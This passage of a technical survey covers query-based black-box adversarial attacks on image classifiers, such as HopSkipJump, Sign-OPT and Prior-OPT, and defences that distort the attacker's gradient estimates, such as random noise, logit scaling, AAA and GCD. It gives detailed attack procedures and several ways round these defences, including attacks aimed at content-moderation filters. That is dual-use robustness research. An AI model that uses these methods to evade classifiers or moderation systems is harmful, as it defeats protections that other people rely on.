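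*Towards Fast LLM Fine-tuning through Zeroth-Order Optimization with Projected Gradient-Aligned Perturbations* (2025) builds a low-dimensional subspace from an approximate gradient and aligns the probes with the gradient inside that subspace. *An Educated Guess* shapes the probes using the inputs to each layer of the network. The network already computes these inputs, and they determine which weight changes can affect the output. On two datasets of small images, this brought the estimates much closer to the true gradient. An attacker who sees only output scores can't observe those inputs and has to use a surrogate model or, like Sahu and colleagues, queries on other images to learn how to shape the probes.

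## Estimating gradients when only the predicted label is visible

Many deployed models give label-only access, meaning they return only the class they predict. A small change to an image rarely changes that class, so the attacker learns nothing about the slope. To estimate it, Ilyas and colleagues built a score from many labels, which usually took millions of queries per image. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) estimate a direction from a few hundred labels by collecting them only at the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes.

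Their attack, HopSkipJump, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as the clean input with heavy noise added. It then moves this image towards the clean input, making the distance $D$ between the two as small as possible while keeping the wrong label. The attack does not use the usual fixed perturbation budget, and the final distance depends on how many queries are available.

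### How close the boundary has to be

Let $M$ be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. The image is adversarial when $M$ is positive, and the attacker can see only whether this is the case. The boundary is where $M=0$, and the gradient of $M$ there is perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker wants to know this direction, called the normal.

When the attacker probes at a distance $r$ in a random direction, almost all of the movement is parallel to the boundary, and only about $r/\sqrt d$ is toward or away from it. On a 224×224 image $\sqrt d=388$, so a probe of length 1 typically gets 0.0026 closer or farther. If a flat boundary lies at a distance $\Delta$, the share of probes that cross it is about $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt d/r)$, which is 16% at $\Delta=r/\sqrt d$ and 0.1% at three times that distance. Much beyond that, every probe returns the same label.

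### One iteration of HopSkipJump

Iteration $t$ of the $\ell_2$ version goes as follows.

1. Run a binary search on the line from the current adversarial point to the clean input, and stop just on the adversarial side of the boundary, at $x_t$. On a 224×224 image this takes about 26 queries.
2. Draw $q=100\sqrt t$ random unit vectors $u_i$ and query the model at each $x_t+ru_i$. Set $y_i=1$ if the answer is adversarial and $y_i=-1$ if it is not.
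3. Average the probes with these signs,
$$\hat g=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^q y_i\,u_i .$$
4. Move from $x_t$ along $\hat g$ by $D/\sqrt t$, halving the step until the new point is adversarial.

The next binary search moves the image back toward the clean input. Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a suitable step size, this process converges to a boundary point where the perturbation is parallel to the normal, a condition that the boundary point nearest the clean input must also satisfy.

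Replacing slopes with signs loses little accuracy. On a flat boundary, the cosine between $\hat g$ and the normal is about $\sqrt{2q/(\pi d)}$ when $q$ is far below $d$. This is 80% of the cosine that the same number of directions would give with exact scores, and an attacker can make up the difference by using 57% more directions. With 100 directions on a 224×224 image, the cosine is only 0.02, so this attack also depends on small gains that add up over many steps.

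The earlier Boundary Attack (2018) walks randomly along the boundary and discards every proposal that the classifier labels correctly. HopSkipJump also uses those proposals, because a probe that gets the correct label is as informative as one that gets a wrong label. Against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, HopSkipJump's median distance from the original image, when any wrong label counted, was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack's medians at the same query counts were 36.86, 31.95 and 2.71. (At a distance of 2.30, each pixel value typically changes by 1.5 levels out of 255.) Forcing a particular wrong label was much harder, with a median distance of 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

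### The radius of the probes

Chen and colleagues prove that if $x_t$ lies exactly on the boundary, then

$$\cos\big(\mathbb{E}\,\hat g,\nabla M(x_t)\big)\ge 1-\frac{9L^2r^2d^2}{8\,\|\nabla M(x_t)\|^2},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient of $M$ changes. As $r$ goes to zero, the mean estimate aligns with the normal. A single estimate aligns with it only if the number of probes also grows far beyond $d$, in which case the step becomes an ordinary gradient step on $M$.

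But a binary search always stops a little short of the boundary. If the probe radius $r$ shrinks while that gap stays the same, eventually no probe crosses the boundary. Chen and colleagues therefore set $r=D/d$ and run the search until the gap is at most $D/d^{3/2}$. The gap is then at most $r/\sqrt d$, so at least about 16% of the probes land on the far side.

With $D=10$ on a 224×224 image, $r$ is 0.000066, and a probe changes a typical pixel value by 0.00000017. That is about 1/23,000 of one 8-bit level, so a service that rounds its input to 8 bits would erase nearly all of the change. Even 32-bit arithmetic is close to its limit, because for pixel values between 0.5 and 1 the change is only about three times the smallest difference it can represent.

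The gap also makes the labels lopsided. If 84 of 100 probes are adversarial, the average label is 0.68, and $\hat g$ contains 0.68 times the plain average of the probes, which is pure noise. Subtracting the average label $\bar y$ removes it:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{i=1}^q (y_i-\bar y)\,u_i .$$

After subtracting the baseline, the 84 common answers each have weight 0.32 and the 16 rare ones each have weight −1.68. With this baseline, the estimate's cosine with the normal at the largest permitted gap is 83% of its value on the boundary, compared with 61% without it. The baseline serves the same purpose as subtracting $f(x)$ in the one-sided estimator.

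In *GeoDA*, Rahmati et al. (2020) tested how the spread of the probes affects their labels. From a point that a binary search had placed near the boundary, they sent 1,000 Gaussian probes at each of several spreads. With too little spread, every probe was adversarial because the search stops on the adversarial side. Every probe was also adversarial with too much spread, because the images were so noisy that the network misclassified them all. In both cases the signed average is just the average of random vectors, and with HopSkipJump's baseline it is exactly zero. Rahmati et al. choose the spread at which about half the probes return the correct label.

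### Flat boundaries and the previous gradient

GeoDA treats the boundary near an image as a plane. It estimates the normal as HopSkipJump does, but then goes back to the clean input and moves out along the normal until the label changes. A rough normal is good enough at first, when there is a lot of distance to save, so each iteration uses about 1.4 times as many probes as the one before. These are the median $\ell_2$ distances for 350 ImageNet photographs on a ResNet-50:

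| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| GeoDA | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| GeoDA, low-frequency probes | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |

HopSkipJump does noticeably worse here than in its own paper, on the same architecture, so such distances are comparable only within one test.

Rahmati and colleagues also let the probes lean toward a unit vector $v$ that the attacker already trusts, by giving them the covariance

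$$C=\beta I+(1-\beta)\,vv^\top .$$

Guided evolutionary strategies stretch their samples in much the same way. Rahmati and colleagues describe $\beta$ as a trade-off between exploitation and exploration. When $\beta$ is 1, the probes have no preferred direction. In their tests, $v$ came from a surrogate model. They suggest using the gradient from the previous iteration instead, or averaging the new estimate with older ones.

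In high dimensions, even $\beta=0.5$ gives $v$ almost none of each probe's squared length, because the variance along $v$ is only twice the variance along any other direction. To give $v$ half of the squared length, $\beta$ has to be about $1/d$. Such a strong weighting creates a problem particular to labels. If $v$ has a cosine of 0.1 with the normal, the part of the probe along $v$ determines about 99% of the answers, so the attacker repeatedly learns that $v$ points across the boundary but learns almost nothing about the other directions.

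### When the model's answers are random

HopSkipJump assumes that the same image always gets the same label. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) replaced 5% of a handwritten-digit classifier's answers with random wrong ones. HopSkipJump's median perturbation rose from 0.006 to 0.022 (distances divided by $\sqrt d$), and it reached 0.036 when 10% of the answers were replaced. Querying each image three times and taking the majority label reduced the perturbation to 0.007 at 5% and 0.013 at 10%, but took about three times as many queries.

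Wrong answers harm the binary search much more than the signed average. A single wrong answer makes the search discard the half of the line that contains the boundary, and with about 15 questions per search and a 5% error rate, more than half of the searches contain at least one. Errors at rate $\nu$ multiply the mean of the signed average by $1-2\nu$, so at 5% the attacker needs only 23% more probes for the same accuracy.

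PopSkipJump therefore replaces the binary search with a statistical one. It assumes that the probability of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve along the line to the clean input, and keeps a probability distribution over the curve's centre, its steepness and the overall error rate. Each query goes to the point where the answer should be most informative. The fitted curve then determines how many probes the next estimate needs, through

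$$\cos\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(d-1)/(q\alpha^2)}},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how strongly a label depends on the side of the boundary. With reliable answers at the boundary, $\alpha=\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which gives the same cosine as before. The search stops when ten more queries there would save ten or fewer probes.

Tiny probes work badly when the probabilities change gradually across the boundary, as they do when a model adds noise to its input, because both sides then give nearly the same mixture of answers. Here $\alpha$ is proportional to the probe radius, so a radius ten times smaller needs 100 times as many probes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use $r=\sqrt d\,D/100$, which on CIFAR-10 is about 1,700 times HopSkipJump's radius and more than half the distance to the clean input. They chose it after finding that HopSkipJump, on a classifier without randomness, did about equally well at all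 radii between these two. The $1/d$ rule evidently makes the radius much smaller than it needs to be, at least for small images.

The upper limit comes from the curvature of the boundary, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not measure. Their rule doesn't carry over directly to photographs, because at 224×224 it would put the probes almost four times as far away as the clean input. On digits and CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump attacked networks with several kinds of randomness, including dropout, input noise and random cropping, and matched HopSkipJump's results on the underlying deterministic network. It needed more queries to do so, up to a million per attack at high noise levels.

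### Searching over directions instead of points

Another family of attacks searches over directions from the clean input. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distance from the clean input to the first adversarial point in direction $\theta$. A small change in $\theta$ usually changes $D(\theta)$ only a little, so the attacker has a continuous function to minimize even though the model returns only labels. OPT, which Minhao Cheng and colleagues published in 2019, applies the one-sided value-based estimator to $D(\theta)$. This takes many queries, because each value of $D$ requires its own binary search.

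Their follow-up, Sign-OPT (2020), needs only one query per direction. It tilts the ray slightly, to $\theta+\sigma u$, and queries the point on the new ray at the old distance $D(\theta)$. If the label there is still correct, the boundary along the new ray is farther away; otherwise it is nearer. Sign-OPT gives each $u$ a plus sign if the boundary is farther and a minus sign if it is nearer, averages the signed directions, and moves $\theta$ the opposite way. As in HopSkipJump, the probes lie around a boundary point, but here they are all at the same distance from the clean input. For orthogonal directions, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, derive an expected cosine that is again close to $\sqrt{2q/(\pi d)}$.

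Ma and colleagues then add surrogate models. A surrogate's $D(\theta)$ also comes from a binary search, which has no derivative, so they find the surrogate's boundary along the ray, hold that distance fixed, and differentiate the surrogate's margin (the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes) with respect to $\theta$. They prove that the result is proportional to the gradient they want.

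The simplest way to use this direction is to treat it as one more probe with a sign. That wastes a good surrogate, because a sign gives it the same weight as a random vector. With 50 probes in total, even a perfect surrogate direction would produce an estimate with a cosine of only 0.14. Their main method, Prior-OPT, works differently:

1. Make the $s$ surrogate directions and $q-s$ random ones perpendicular to each other.
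2. Combine the random ones into a single vector by the sign method, at one query each.
3. Measure the slope of $D$ along each surrogate direction and along the combined vector, using binary searches.
4. Add these directions up, weighted by their slopes.

If the surrogate directions have cosines $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_s$ with the true gradient, the expected squared cosine of the result is

$$\sum_i\alpha_i^2+\frac{1}{d-s}\left(\frac2\pi(q-s-1)+1\right)\left(1-\sum_i\alpha_i^2\right).$$

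This is close to the formula for a score-based attack that probes the prior separately, except that the contribution of the random directions is multiplied by $2/\pi$.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) changes how the attack uses its gradient estimates. Its ARS-OPT method keeps a second direction, $m_t$, that accumulates past updates, and estimates the gradient at a point between $\theta_t$ and $m_t$ instead of at $\theta_t$. It updates $\theta_t$ with a cautious version of the estimate and $m_t$ with a version scaled up to be unbiased. PARS-OPT adds surrogates, as Prior-OPT does. The table gives mean $\ell_2$ distances over 1,000 ImageNet photographs for Inception v4 and a Swin Transformer, a more recent type of network.

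| Attack | Inception v4, 2,000 queries | Inception v4, 10,000 | Inception v4, targeted, 20,000 | Swin, 10,000 | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| GeoDA | 20.12 | 9.69 | – | 19.12 | – |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 18.33 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
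| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |
| ARS-OPT, coarse probes | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |

For scale, these papers count an attack as successful when the distance is below 16.4 for Inception v4 and 12.3 for Swin.

Surrogates help most in untargeted attacks with few queries. In long targeted attacks they help almost not at all, and on Inception v4 Prior-OPT ends up worse than Sign-OPT. Looking ahead, by contrast, helps targeted attacks a lot, but on Inception v4 with 10,000 queries ARS-OPT is slightly worse than Sign-OPT. The method in the last row draws its probes from images of 56×56 pixels. By 10,000 queries, this restriction helps about as much as surrogates do, and it doesn't require another model.

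Xu and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their method has an error of order $1/T^2$ after $T$ steps on smooth convex functions, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for a variant of Sign-OPT. This difference probably doesn't explain the results in the table, because $D(\theta)$ is not guaranteed to be convex and, without surrogates, their bound starts to shrink appreciably only when the total number of queries is comparable to $d$, which is at least 150,528 here.

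They also attacked CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. Within 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images, ARS-OPT on 30.7%, Prior-OPT with two surrogates on 73.4% and PARS-OPT on 78.8%.

### Which pixels the estimate gets right

A gradient estimate with a cosine of 0.02 can still guide some pixels better than others. *Bias in Zeroth-Order Normal Estimation for Decision-Based Attacks* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) finds that small-step probing with limited queries gives reliable directions for only a small set of important pixels. Random fluctuations dominate the estimates for most other pixels, so the attack leaves unnecessary changes in pixels that do little to fool the model.

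In HopSkipJump's average, the signal at a pixel value is proportional to its entry in the unit normal, while the noise is about the same everywhere. The sign is right at least 84% of the time only where the signal is at least as large as the noise, which requires a squared entry of at least $\pi/(2q)$. Since the squared entries add up to 1, at most $2q/\pi$ of them can be that large. With $q = 100$ probes, the sign can be this reliable at no more than 63 of the 150,528 pixel values.

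Important pixels tend to change more during an attack, so the paper's remedy, Sensitivity-Aware Rescaling, uses the size of the current perturbation at each pixel as a measure of that pixel's importance. It suppresses noise at less important pixels and shifts the perturbation toward more important ones. This makes the perturbations smaller and less visible for the same number of queries. *Polishing Decision-Based Adversarial Noise With a Customized Sampling* (2020) had already applied the idea to the sampling itself, and derived that the variance of the probes at each pixel should grow linearly with the size of the current noise there.

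Both methods rely on the perturbation the attack has already found, so errors in it can carry over. For example, a pixel may have changed a lot only because the starting image happened to differ there. *SeRI* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) tests a region's importance directly, which requires extra queries. It scales the perturbation in the region up and then down, compares the distance to the boundary in each case, and repeats this on smaller and smaller parts of the region. *TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) also uses the current perturbation, but searches along a weighted mixture of the perturbation's direction and the estimated normal.

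### The queries before the first estimate

All these methods need an adversarial point to start from, and in a targeted attack finding a good one can use up much of a small query budget. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) study this problem for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. They took the signs of the difference between the clean input and a photograph of the target class, and checked whether moving the input in that direction ever produced the target label. On ImageNet this worked 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for photographs of other classes. Their attack generates many varied directions towards the target class, tests each with a single query, and then improves a successful one by flipping blocks of signs, without estimating a gradient. It had the highest success rate of the six attacks they compared at every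 budget from 500 to 5,000 queries.

The number of queries may also be the wrong thing to minimize, since some queries can hurt the attacker more than others. A content-moderation system might review or penalize an account each time it flags an image, and HopSkipJump sends images on both sides of the boundary. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) replaces the binary search with a more conservative one that relies less on flagged queries, and also modifies the gradient estimate.

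## Defences that corrupt the attacker's gradient estimate

All the query attacks described so far compare a model's answers to slightly different inputs. The differences between those answers are small, so a defender can distort them with changes that ordinary users hardly notice. The defender can apply the same change to every query, so it doesn't have to recognize an attack.

### Noise in every query

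The random noise defence adds Gaussian noise to each input before the model classifies it, so a query at $x$ returns $f(x+\nu v)$, where $v$ is a new noise vector for each query. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) found that a little noise stopped most query attacks and hardly affected accuracy. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) worked out when the defence helps.

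Suppose the attacker uses the two-point estimator with smoothing width $\sigma$, and the loss is nearly linear over the samples. Each difference quotient is then

$$\frac{f(x+\sigma u+\nu v_1)-f(x-\sigma u+\nu v_2)}{2\sigma}\approx g\cdot u+\frac{\nu}{2\sigma}\,g\cdot(v_1-v_2).$$

The first term is the slope the attacker wants, with typical size $\|g\|$, and the second is noise from the defence, with typical size $\nu\|g\|/(\sqrt2\,\sigma)$. The defender's noise is divided by the probe size, so it is larger for small probes. With the NES attack's $\sigma=0.001$ and a defence with $\nu=0.02$, the noise is 14 times as large as the signal. To get the same accuracy as without the defence, the attacker needs $1+\nu^2/2\sigma^2$ times as many directions, which is 201 times as many here but only 3 times as many at $\sigma=0.01$.

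An attacker who knows about the defence can therefore use larger probes. Qin and colleagues found that NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when $\nu$ and $\sigma$ were both 0.01, and they criticized earlier work for overrating small noise as a defence. But larger probes measure the slope of a more heavily smoothed loss. On ImageNet, raising the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

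The attacker can also send each query $M$ times and average the answers, which divides the variance of the noise by $M$. With $N$ queries in total, the squared cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about

$$\frac{N}{2d\,(M+\nu^2/2\sigma^2)}.$$

This is largest at $M=1$, so new directions are a better use of queries than repeats when estimating a gradient. The experimental results are roughly consistent with this. With $\nu=0.02$ and a limit of 10,000 queries, ten repeats raised the success rate of NES from 51.6% to 55.7% on CIFAR-10 and lowered it from 23.8% to 21.9% on ImageNet. The success rate of Square Attack rose much more, from 69.9% to 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.7% to 82.9% on ImageNet. Square Attack accepts or rejects each proposal after a single comparison, so a more reliable comparison is worth the extra queries.

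Qin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far a gradient-estimating attack can remain from a stationary point. Part of the bound does not shrink as $M$ grows, so they conclude that averaging has a limited effect. That doesn't follow, because an upper bound on the attacker's error can be loose. With unlimited repeats, the attacker would know the loss smoothed at width $\nu$ exactly. This smoothed loss is never steeper than the original, so estimating its gradient should be no harder than attacking an undefended model.

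The next table gives attack success rates for a CIFAR-10 network after Qin and colleagues tuned the probe size and the number of repeats for each attack.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | NES | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 93.6% | 95% | 52% | 88% |
| Noise, ν = 0.05, after fine-tuning on noisy images | 92.4% | 48% | 16% | 62% |
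| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 19% | 38% | 50% |
| Adversarial training with noise, ν = 0.05 | 87.4% | 16% | 11% | 27% |

Noise without fine-tuning lowers accuracy by 3 points and barely slows NES. Fine-tuning lets the network tolerate more noise, which makes the defence much stronger. On ImageNet, noise with $\nu=0.02$ lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 74.9% to 73.0%.

### Averaging over the defence's randomness

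If the attacker can compute gradients, averaging takes far fewer samples. Let $t$ be the random change that the defence makes to its input. Expectation over transformation (EOT) follows the gradient of the average loss,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_t\,[f(t(x))]=\mathbb{E}_t\,[\nabla f(t(x))],$$

and estimates it from a few random draws at each step. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the method to make adversarial images that keep working when the camera angle or viewpoint changes.

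EOT averages gradients over samples from the defender's distribution. Against Gaussian input noise of scale $\nu$, it follows the gradient of the smoothed loss with $\sigma=\nu$, and it becomes PGD as $\nu$ goes to zero. Attackers who see only scores can similarly average repeated queries.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used EOT to break several published defences. They examined nine defences from a single conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full access, and found that seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. These defences gave the attacker useless gradients while the adversarial examples were still there. There were three causes:

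- A step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, gives a gradient that is missing or wrong. Athalye and colleagues ran this step normally but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Randomness makes the gradient from any single run unreliable, and EOT averages it out.
- A long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode. A change of variables lets the attacker avoid differentiating through the chain.

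The attacks in "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) completely broke six of the seven defences it identified as relying on obfuscated gradients, and partially broke the other. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for thermometer encoding and for a defence that randomly resizes and pads images. Adversarial training, which does not hide gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

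### Why evaluators also run attacks without gradients

If PGD fails, either the model is robust or its gradients are misleading. An attack that needs no gradient can help tell these apart. An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker with only scores can do, so a score-based attack that beats PGD shows that PGD was not working properly. This is one of five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. The others are that

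- one-step attacks beat iterative ones,
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses,
- a larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate, and
- an unlimited budget doesn't bring it to 100%.

A defence can hide its gradients without showing any of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) make this point about networks with injected noise in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. By then it had become common to treat the list as a sufficient test.

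Random defences also let an attacker succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly. If a model misclassifies an image on 10% of its random draws, an attacker who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one error. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) that defences against attackers with full access should avoid randomness when possible. In their view, removing the randomness makes a defence easier to evaluate and does not weaken one that is truly robust.

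### Random scaling of the scores

A defender who only wants to stop score-based attacks can leave the input alone and change the scores. Random logit scaling (RLS) multiplies all of a model's logits, the raw outputs before conversion to probabilities, by a random factor $m$. The most likely class stays the same, so accuracy does too. The ratio between two probabilities becomes

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'}=\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

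Suppose a model gives two classes probabilities of 60% and 40%. With $m=0.5$ it reports 55% for the first class, and with $m=10$ it reports 98%. These swings easily hide the effect of a small probe.

*Random Logit Scaling* draws $m$ uniformly between 0.5 and either 10 or 1,000. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the wider range cut Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 48.5% and NES's from 99.3% to 56.9%. But the defence makes the model's reported confidence less trustworthy. On CIFAR-10, calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and 4.5% with the wider one.

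Averaging weakens this defence as well. Against the narrower range, repeating each query ten times raised Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 40.5% to 55.5%, and repeating it 100 times raised the rate to 74.1%.

There is also a way to remove the random factor without averaging. Let $z_1$ be the logit of the correct class, $z_2$ that of the runner-up and $z_3$ that of some other class. Scaling multiplies every difference between logits by $m$, so it leaves the ratio

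$$\frac{z_1-z_2}{z_1-z_3}$$

unchanged. The ratio reaches zero when the correct class loses its lead, so an attacker can use it as the loss and compute it from one query. Probabilities work too, because the differences between their logarithms are the differences between the scaled logits. Rounding would get in the way, since a large $m$ pushes most probabilities very close to zero. But *Random Logit Scaling* assumes that the attacker receives the scaled logits themselves, and its adaptive tests rely on averaging.

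### A false slope without randomness

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes AAA, a deterministic defence that also keeps the predicted class. AAA changes the reported margin, the gap between the top two logits, which an attacker tries to reduce to zero. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals, for example 6 units wide, and reverses the slope inside each one. As the true margin falls from 6 to 0, the reported margin rises from 0 to 6, so steps in the right direction look wrong to the attacker.

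The defence finds logits that give both the false margin and a well-calibrated confidence. On CIFAR-10, calibration error fell from 3.5% to 2.5%. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack with a budget of 8/255, the defended network still classified 80.6% of images correctly, compared with 0.1% for the same network without a defence and 67.4% for an adversarially trained one.

An attacker who suspects this defence can search in the opposite direction, which lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 57.3% after 100 queries. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a second version, AAA-sine, which adds a wave to the true margin so that the reported slope is wrong in some places and right in others. With this version, accuracy stayed above 76% whichever way the attacker searched.

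The Pendulum attack in *Random Logit Scaling* gets past the wave by changing direction whenever it has made no progress for a set number of steps. It first lowers the reported margin, then raises it to get over the next peak, then lowers it again. With a limit of ten steps, this raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the average number of queries per successful attack rose from 115 to 2,946.

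Smoothing should also work against a wave. If the margins at the sampled points have a standard deviation $s$ and the wave has period $\tau$, averaging multiplies the wave's height by $e^{-2\pi^2s^2/\tau^2}$. With the wave height that Chen and colleagues use, the smoothed slope has the right sign everywhere once $s$ exceeds about $0.27\tau$, or 1.6 units for a period of 6. However, random noise strong enough to change the margin that much may also ruin the image.

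### The Gradient Confusion Defence

The Gradient Confusion Defence (GCD) is newer than AAA and random scaling, and is also deterministic. AAA distorts the margin regardless of how it depends on the image, whereas GCD uses the model's gradients to choose scores that lead the attacker away from the true gradient direction.

Let $y$ be the model's probabilities and $\tilde y$ the ones it returns. Here $f$ is the gap between the top two probabilities in $y$, which the attacker wants to lower, and $\tilde f$ is the same gap in $\tilde y$. The defence would ideally solve

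$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla\tilde f(x)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|\tilde y-y\|_1\le\xi,$$

with $\tilde y$ a valid set of probabilities that has the same top class as $y$. The distortion limit $\xi$ is 0.5, which allows the defence to move 25 percentage points of probability between classes.

This problem is hard to solve directly because $\nabla\tilde f$ depends on what the defence would return at neighbouring inputs. GCD instead assumes that the altered logits change with the image exactly as the true logits do. Let $J$ be the matrix that turns a gradient with respect to the logits into a gradient with respect to the image. The defence then works as follows.

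1. Compute the target direction $-J^\top J\,\nabla_z f$, where $\nabla_z$ is the gradient with respect to the logits.
2. Search for probabilities $\tilde y$ within the distortion limit whose $\nabla_z\tilde f$ has the largest inner product with this target. On ImageNet, the search changes only 20 of the 1,000 classes.
3. Rescale $\tilde y$ so that it sums to one, and restore the original top class if it has changed.

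This step assumes that similar scores have similar derivatives, which is questionable because the defence needs scores that are close to the true ones but have a different gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* justifies the assumption by the experimental results.

There is also a limit on how far the visible gradient can turn. As long as the top two classes keep their order, the entries of $\nabla_z\tilde f$ have the same signs as those of $\nabla_z f$, positive for the top class and negative for the rest. If $J^\top J$ were a multiple of the identity, the two image gradients therefore could not be more than 90° apart. Real networks don't meet this condition exactly, but all the measured angles were below 90°. They ranged from 24.5° to 84.4° on ten ImageNet images, with many near 50°. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed around 25° to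 28° during an attack, while for AAA-sine it soon settled at 8° to 10°.

### What the theorems bound

The analysis of gradient-estimating attacks considers a defence that gives the true scores with probability $p$ and the altered ones otherwise. After $T$ steps,

$$p\;\overline{\|\nabla f\|^2}+(1-p)\;\overline{\nabla f\cdot\nabla\tilde f}\;\le\;\frac{C}{\sqrt T},$$

where the bars are averages over the attack, the gradients belong to slightly smoothed versions of $f$ and $\tilde f$, and $C$ depends on $p$ but not on $T$. The actual defence has $p=0$, so the first term vanishes. What remains is an upper limit on the average inner product, which says nothing about the size of the true gradient or how quickly the attack succeeds. The paper divides by $p$ and points out that the bound on the true gradient grows without limit as $p$ goes to zero. But an infinite upper bound gives no information,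 and it doesn't show that an attack must be slow.

The theorem about random search is more useful because it gives a lower bound. If the true and visible gradients differ by an angle $\theta$, an attacker who tries a tiny Gaussian step misjudges it with probability at least $\theta/\pi$, minus a correction for curvature. At 50°, the bound is 28% before the correction. The correction grows with the step size and the number of dimensions, so the bound is of little use for Square Attack, which changes whole squares by large amounts.

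An angle of 50° by itself hinders an attacker only a little. The cosine is 0.64, so an attacker estimating the gradient from a few random directions would need about 2.4 times as many queries to make up for it, compared with 105 times as many at 84.4°.

### Results and adaptive attacks

These are success rates with at most 1,000 queries and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. SignHunter searches by flipping the signs of groups of pixel values.

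| Network and attack | No defence | Random noise, ν = 0.01 | RLS, 0.5 to 10 | AAA-sine | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Square Attack | 99.4% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, SignHunter | 99.0% | 66.5% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Bandits | 98.0% | 41.5% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, Bandits | 87.1% | 45.6% | 47.8% | 37.9% | 35.7% |

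GCD does best in three of the four rows, without lowering accuracy. AAA-sine does better on a vision transformer. Square Attack succeeded on 26.7% of ImageNet images against AAA-sine and 33.8% against GCD, while SignHunter succeeded on 15.1% and 21.4%, respectively.

The comparison with GCD uses the narrower range for random scaling. In the random scaling paper, the wider range held the Bandits attack to a 1.6% success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, even with 10,000 queries. GCD is therefore not clearly stronger than random scaling against attacks that ignore the defence.

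Successful Square attacks on the CIFAR-10 network took an average of 11 queries under GCD, compared with 112 without it. This suggests that most successes came from the initial stripes or soon after, and that the search rarely succeeded later. GCD can mislead a search, but it doesn't protect against a perturbation that already changes the predicted class.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* also tries two adaptive versions of Square Attack on the vision transformer:

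| Defence | Average of ten repeats | Pendulum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| RLS | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| GCD | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

GCD does best in the last column, but neither adaptive attack is well suited to testing it. GCD is deterministic, so repeating a query ten times returns the same answer and wastes nine queries. Ordinary Square Attack did better against GCD than both adaptive attacks, at 33.8%. If that is taken as GCD's worst case, its lead over random scaling falls to 2.4 points, about one standard error with 1,000 images. An attack designed around GCD's rule for altering scores would be a harder test.

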